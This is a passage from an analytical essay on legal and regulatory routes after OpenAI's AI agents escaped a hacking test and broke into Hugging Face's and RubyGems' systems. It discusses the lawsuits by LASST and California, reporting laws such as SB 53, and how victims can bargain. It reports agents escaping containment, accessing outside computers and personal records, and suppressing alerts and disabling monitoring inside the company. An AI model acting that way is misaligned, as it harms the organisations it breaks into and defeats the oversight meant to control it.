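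California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, avoids some of these difficulties. It has no $5,000 minimum loss, allows three years to sue, and lets a computer's owner recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder had altered anything. It also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, so the firm need not have accessed it directly. But the firm must have acted *knowingly*, and OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only afterwards.

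AB 316, a California law in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove their case, and a firm may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else shares the blame. The law is most useful in negligence suits, where a firm might otherwise claim that the agents' own choices, and not its poor supervision, caused the damage. It helps less under the anti-hacking law, because a firm can still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing.

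| Legal route | State of mind the victim must prove | Main difficulty after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Federal computer crime statute | Intentional access | Nobody at the firm meant the agents to get in |
| California's anti-hacking law | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | The firm may have found out only later |
| Negligence | None, since lack of reasonable care is enough | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss |

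### A non-profit asks for an order

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought it was the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by entering Hugging Face's computers, taking data from them and introducing malicious code. It cites AB 316 to counter the defense that the agents were to blame. But only the owner of the computers or data can sue directly under the anti-hacking law, so LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over almost any unlawful business practice if they have lost money or property because of it.

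LASST claims as its loss the "dozens of hours of work" that its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A 2023 ruling supports this kind of claim. California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, though the court did not count time spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could still object that explaining AI risks to officials is LASST's ordinary work, and that OpenAI's agents never touched LASST.

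LASST is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" anyone's computers without authorisation, including through agents. It does not ask for damages, which a private plaintiff could not get under the Unfair Competition Law. The law already forbids such access, but an order would add the threat of punishment for contempt. However, if another group of agents escaped and OpenAI found out a week later, the company could argue that it had not acted "knowingly" and so had obeyed the order. An order to run a particular monitor, or to keep tests off the internet, would prevent more harm and be easier to check.

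OpenAI called the July intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California calls it a public nuisance

California's justice department was already investigating the July intrusion. It announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI the day LASST sued, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI.

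In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that it misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control. He dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He thus treats the July event as a poorly contained test, an interpretation Delangue gave up when he described the event as unprecedented.

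Neither of the state's claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean water or passable roads. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law concerns what OpenAI told its users and the public about its testing.

Nuisance claims against products and technologies have had mixed success. California courts ordered three companies that had promoted lead paint to pay for removing it from homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker because it thought the claim stretched the doctrine too far. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public. Bonta answers that a future escape could threaten anything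 that relies on a computer or an internet connection.

His strongest new evidence is his report that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those agents may never have left OpenAI's network, so the figure is not directly comparable with the seven cases made public by the end of September. But it does suggest that partners who counted incidents from the news missed many of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about intrusions, and that the state says some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

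The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance, pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. The penalties are $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for the company, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. None of this money would compensate Hugging Face.

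OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He said the company would keep working with the attorney general. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

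By 5 December, the state's suit was less than three weeks old and LASST's was less than ten. A contested case of this size can take years, so a victim negotiating that month could not count on a ruling to cite.

### Why Hugging Face is not a plaintiff

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, for what he called structural reasons. He did not specify them, but the likely ones are Hugging Face's business with OpenAI, OpenAI's control of the evidence and the planned sale to Nvidia.

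Another suit was also brought without the harmed firms. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, and Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists harms to a university's digital library, an Australian health database and the Philadelphia police, none of which is a plaintiff. The non-profits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found that no defendant had responded by the next day.

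Hugging Face's restraint looks at least partly like weakness, though one could also read it as evidence that a norm is working. When Delangue told CNN that he did not want to sue, he sounded much like Shasta County's ranchers, who thought badly of neighbours who sued. But the ranchers who held back usually got something in return, such as labour, feed or a favour owed, and Hugging Face had received little by the end of August.

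The suits also show that two firms cannot settle the whole matter between themselves. Even if Hugging Face forgave OpenAI completely, the attorney general could still sue, because his claim concerns danger to the public, not Hugging Face's losses. His power to sue helps with prevention and perhaps with disclosure, since courts can force OpenAI to hand over records, but it does nothing for compensation. After three suits, nobody has yet asked a court to make OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's clean-up.

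### Reporting laws that missed the intrusion

Courts act months or years after a harm. Reporting laws are supposed to ensure that officials learn of one within days, but California's did not apply to the most notorious escape of the year, even though it began at a company based in San Francisco.

The law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives the largest developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, rather than the public. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the harm must be on a scale such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt in July, and the $100 million Delangue requested was a tenth of the financial threshold. According to GovAI, state officials concluded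 that the intrusion did not have to be reported.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which comes closer to this case. But it exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Lawyers could dispute that reading, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays contained, because developers would otherwise have to report every successful experiment, but it makes much less sense once the agents have broken into somebody else's computers.

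Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it is still strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed his tougher bill the year before. Wiener's account of the politics is reasonable, but it does not help victims.

OpenAI sent European officials a report, which they judged insufficient. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other firms running similar tests therefore had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

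GovAI makes seven proposals, and the events of 2026 give a fair idea of what each would have done:

- *Include near misses.* OpenAI would have had to report the escapes of May and June, before any agent reached Hugging Face's production systems.
- *Include training, testing and internal use*, which is where nearly all the known incidents began.
- *Require independent investigations of serious cases.* Investigators could then have looked into the decisions of OpenAI's staff, which METR and Redwood did not cover.
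- *Make agents easier to attribute.* A reliable mark would work like a cattle brand, and might have saved RubyGems four months.
- *Specify which data developers must keep*, so that an incident found late still leaves a record.
- *Try out safe harbours*, which would protect firms that report early and candidly.
- *Require a plan to fix the fault*, with officials checking that the firm carries it out and other firms learning from it.

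These proposals would help a lot with disclosure and prevention, but none would compensate victims, who would still have to negotiate or sue. A safe harbour should cover only the regulator's penalties, so that victims keep their legal claims.

### Federal measures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Subpoenas let the FTC obtain company records that no victim can.

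Consumer protection law is a poor match for most agent-caused harm. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Philadelphia police were harmed, but not as customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. The FTC could more easily act on misleading promises about safety, as California has. It would also struggle to get money for victims, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the commission could not obtain it through its usual power to seek injunctions.

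The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal measure, exempts adversarial testing, in which a developer tries to elicit a model's most harmful behavior. If the exemption covers hacking tests like ExploitGym, the Act has the same weakness as California's reporting law. Ending the exemption once an agent reaches an outside system would protect honest testing without excusing the accidents it causes.

AI companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against. Auditors could still see how a firm runs its tests in an ordinary week, which rival firms never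 can. A harmed firm should ask whether the responsible firm's auditor has examined the incident and whether it may read the findings.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Laws affect people who never go to court. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser explained how in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), a study of divorce. Most divorcing couples settle, but each spouse has some idea of what a judge would order and will not accept much less. The law therefore gives each spouse what Mnookin and Kornhauser call a bargaining endowment. If judges usually award the mother custody, for example, the father has to offer something to get more time with the children, even though no judge hears the case.

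They listed other influences on the outcome: what each parent wants, how uncertain the court's decision is and how each parent feels about risk, the costs of negotiating and litigating, and how strategically each parent behaves. Uncertainty favours the side that would be hurt less by losing. A parent who could not bear to lose custody may give up money to avoid a trial, and a small company that could not survive losing a lawsuit will take a lower offer.

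The bargaining formula from the sixth test shows how much a legal change can be worth. Suppose a victim would win $50 million if it succeeded in court, each side's legal fees would be $5 million, and a break would cost the victim $20 million in lost business and the responsible firm $5 million. (All the figures are invented.)

If the victim has a 30% chance of winning, the suit is worth $15 million before fees and $10 million after them. It would cost the responsible firm $20 million. The formula gives a payment of (10 + 20 + 5 − 20) ÷ 2, or $7.5 million. But the victim would lose $20 million of business by suing to gain $10 million, so the responsible firm has good reason to doubt that it will sue and may offer nothing.

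Now suppose lawmakers remove a defence, as California did with AB 316, and the victim's chance of winning rises to 60%. The suit is then worth $25 million to the victim and costs the firm $35 million, so the payment becomes (25 + 35 + 5 − 20) ÷ 2, or $22.5 million. The victim would now gain by suing even after losing the business, so the firm should believe the threat. Even a victim who never files a claim gains at least $15 million from the change.

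Ellickson's ranchers are the main evidence against this theory. They barely knew the law on liability and settled disputes the same way on either side of a legal boundary. The theory fits companies better, since they have lawyers to estimate their chances in court. But those estimates are less reliable when the law is unclear, and in December 2026 a lawyer could reasonably give OpenAI and Hugging Face very different odds.

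### Does the law help informal settlement or crowd it out?

A stronger legal claim gives the victim more bargaining power, but it could also make the two sides less willing to deal with each other informally.

The best-known evidence that law can crowd out good behaviour comes from ten day-care centres in Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late arrivals at those centres rose and settled at about twice their former level. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents went on arriving late. The researchers argued that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them think of the teacher's extra time as a service with a price.

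AI firms could make the same shift. A company that pays $2,500 for each escape may feel that it owes the victim nothing more. The comparison has limits, since the parents were individuals with a conscience and the fine was tiny. A penalty of billions would deter a firm even if no one there felt guilty.

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) found that middling enforcement did worst in experiments where people decided whether to keep a contract. Weak enforcement could encourage honesty because people then chose their partners carefully, and strong enforcement deterred breaches. Under middling enforcement, people relied on the law instead of their own judgement, but the law was too weak to deter breaches. American law on escaped agents seems to resemble the middle case, since it offers several possible legal claims but there are serious doubts about each.

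For AI firms, the more immediate danger is that lawsuits will make them less candid. LASST built much of its case on OpenAI's own technical report and on an independent study that OpenAI had allowed. A cautious lawyer would now advise the next firm to publish less and refuse independent studies. OpenAI has kept publishing so far. In early October, days after LASST sued, it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research on how hard more capable models are to supervise. Bonta then cited both against it. OpenAI has given the state's investigators little, however, which suggests that lawsuits make a firm less willing to cooperate with investigators before they make it publish less.

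Suits by third parties also reduce what a settlement is worth to the responsible firm. The firm would pay Hugging Face partly to end the dispute, which it cannot do while LASST and the state are suing over the same event. Firms that try to cooperate with each other may also be sued for it. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

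The evidence that law supports private settlement comes from closer cases. Frank Ellis built his fence after a county supervisor threatened to change the law. Car manufacturers gave their dealers better terms after Congress passed a statute under which dealers almost never won. The Maghribi traders and the diamond dealers, who are supposed to have managed without the state, both used courts to back up their own judgments. In each case people still settled most disputes privately, but the law gave the stronger party a reason to negotiate.

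Under American rules of evidence, a victim generally cannot use a firm's offer to settle, or a repair it made after the accident, to prove that the firm was at fault. OpenAI can therefore offer Hugging Face money and fix its own sandboxes as part of an informal settlement without helping anyone sue it. The rules do not protect a public explanation of what went wrong, which may be part of why firms apologise for delays more readily than for the harm itself.

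On balance, law seems to support norms of compensation and threaten norms of disclosure. The day-care fine could weaken a norm because the parents were already behaving fairly well. AI firms had no custom of compensating their victims in 2026, so legal claims could hardly displace one. They did have a new custom of disclosing incidents. Lawmakers who want to keep it should make disclosure compulsory, so that firms that disclose are no worse off than firms that stay silent, and should leave victims' right to compensation unchanged.

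### Choosing a route

A harmed firm should first protect its right to sue, even if it never expects to sue. It can ask the responsible firm to keep its records and to sign a tolling agreement, a promise not to count the time spent negotiating towards any legal deadline. It should also make every report the law requires, because no settlement can excuse either firm from reporting. Then it can go through the seven tests.

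| Test | A private settlement will do if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Close dealings | Each firm can reward or punish the other | Formal claim |
| Making good pays | Refusing would cost the responsible firm more | Formal claim |
| A judge and a penalty | Both accept a judge, or agree without one | Formal claim if they still disagree by a fixed date |
| Agreement on what is owed | They agree on a sum, or on how to calculate it | Formal claim if they still disagree by a fixed date |
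| Outsiders | The agents reached nobody else, and the same flaw does not threaten others | Public reporting, and an official if outsiders go unpaid |
| The weaker side | It could leave or sue, and the other side knows it | Formal claim, or an official if it cannot afford one |
| First time | The harm is of a familiar kind, and the firm has searched its records and found nothing similar | Public reporting, and an official if the firm hid an earlier case |

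A firm that passes all seven tests can settle privately. If it fails only on outsiders or on novelty, the two firms can still agree on payment between themselves, but they should publish what happened, how the agents got out and whom they reached. Publishing warns other firms about a new kind of harm and lets partners know how often a repeated one has occurred. A formal claim means a lawyer's letter demanding a sum by a given date, followed by a lawsuit if necessary. Most such claims will also settle, on better terms.

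There are two exceptions. The tests about leverage only predict whether the responsible firm will pay, so a victim who already has a fair offer should take it, whatever the tests predicted. A victim whose loss is smaller than a lawyer's bill should complain to an attorney general or join with other victims instead of suing alone. Officials can also use the table to check which results in its last column apply and whether anyone is acting on them.

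The Hugging Face incident meets, or nearly meets, the condition that the parties have close dealings. It fails the conditions concerning a judge and what OpenAI owed. The incident also involved outsiders, including the owners of the customer datasets that the agents read. Although the kind of attack was new, OpenAI's agents had escaped before. These facts called for public reporting, and OpenAI and Hugging Face did most of it voluntarily.

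A formal claim for compensation was warranted once Delangue's requests had gone unanswered for a fixed time, perhaps sixty days. Hugging Face would do better to claim its documented clean-up costs, which a court could award, than $100 million for the community. It would probably sue for negligence and under the state's anti-hacking law. The federal deadline is July 2028, and the deadline under the anti-hacking law is a year later. Hugging Face may still decide that its dealings with OpenAI are worth more than those costs. It can reasonably make that choice about its own losses, but it cannot make it for the owners of the datasets, and Bonta was right not to wait for the company.

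The RubyGems case fails nearly every test for relying on informal norms. OpenAI would lose little if it refused to cooperate and RubyGems' team never spoke to it again. The two have no common judge and no agreed way to value four days of closed sign-ups. The attack also affected outsiders, and the public learned of OpenAI's suspected role from researchers.

RubyGems should make a formal claim, either directly or through the state. The team could bill OpenAI for its hours, which costs nothing and would at least get an answer. If OpenAI refused, a lawsuit might cost more than the clean-up did, and RubyGems would first have to prove whose agents they were. An attorney general can demand the logs that would show this. California's suit already lists the RubyGems attack among OpenAI's earlier incidents, so the state has taken up the public part of the claim. RubyGems should send its records and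 costs to Attorney General Bonta's office and ask that any settlement with OpenAI include repayment for the organisations its agents disrupted.
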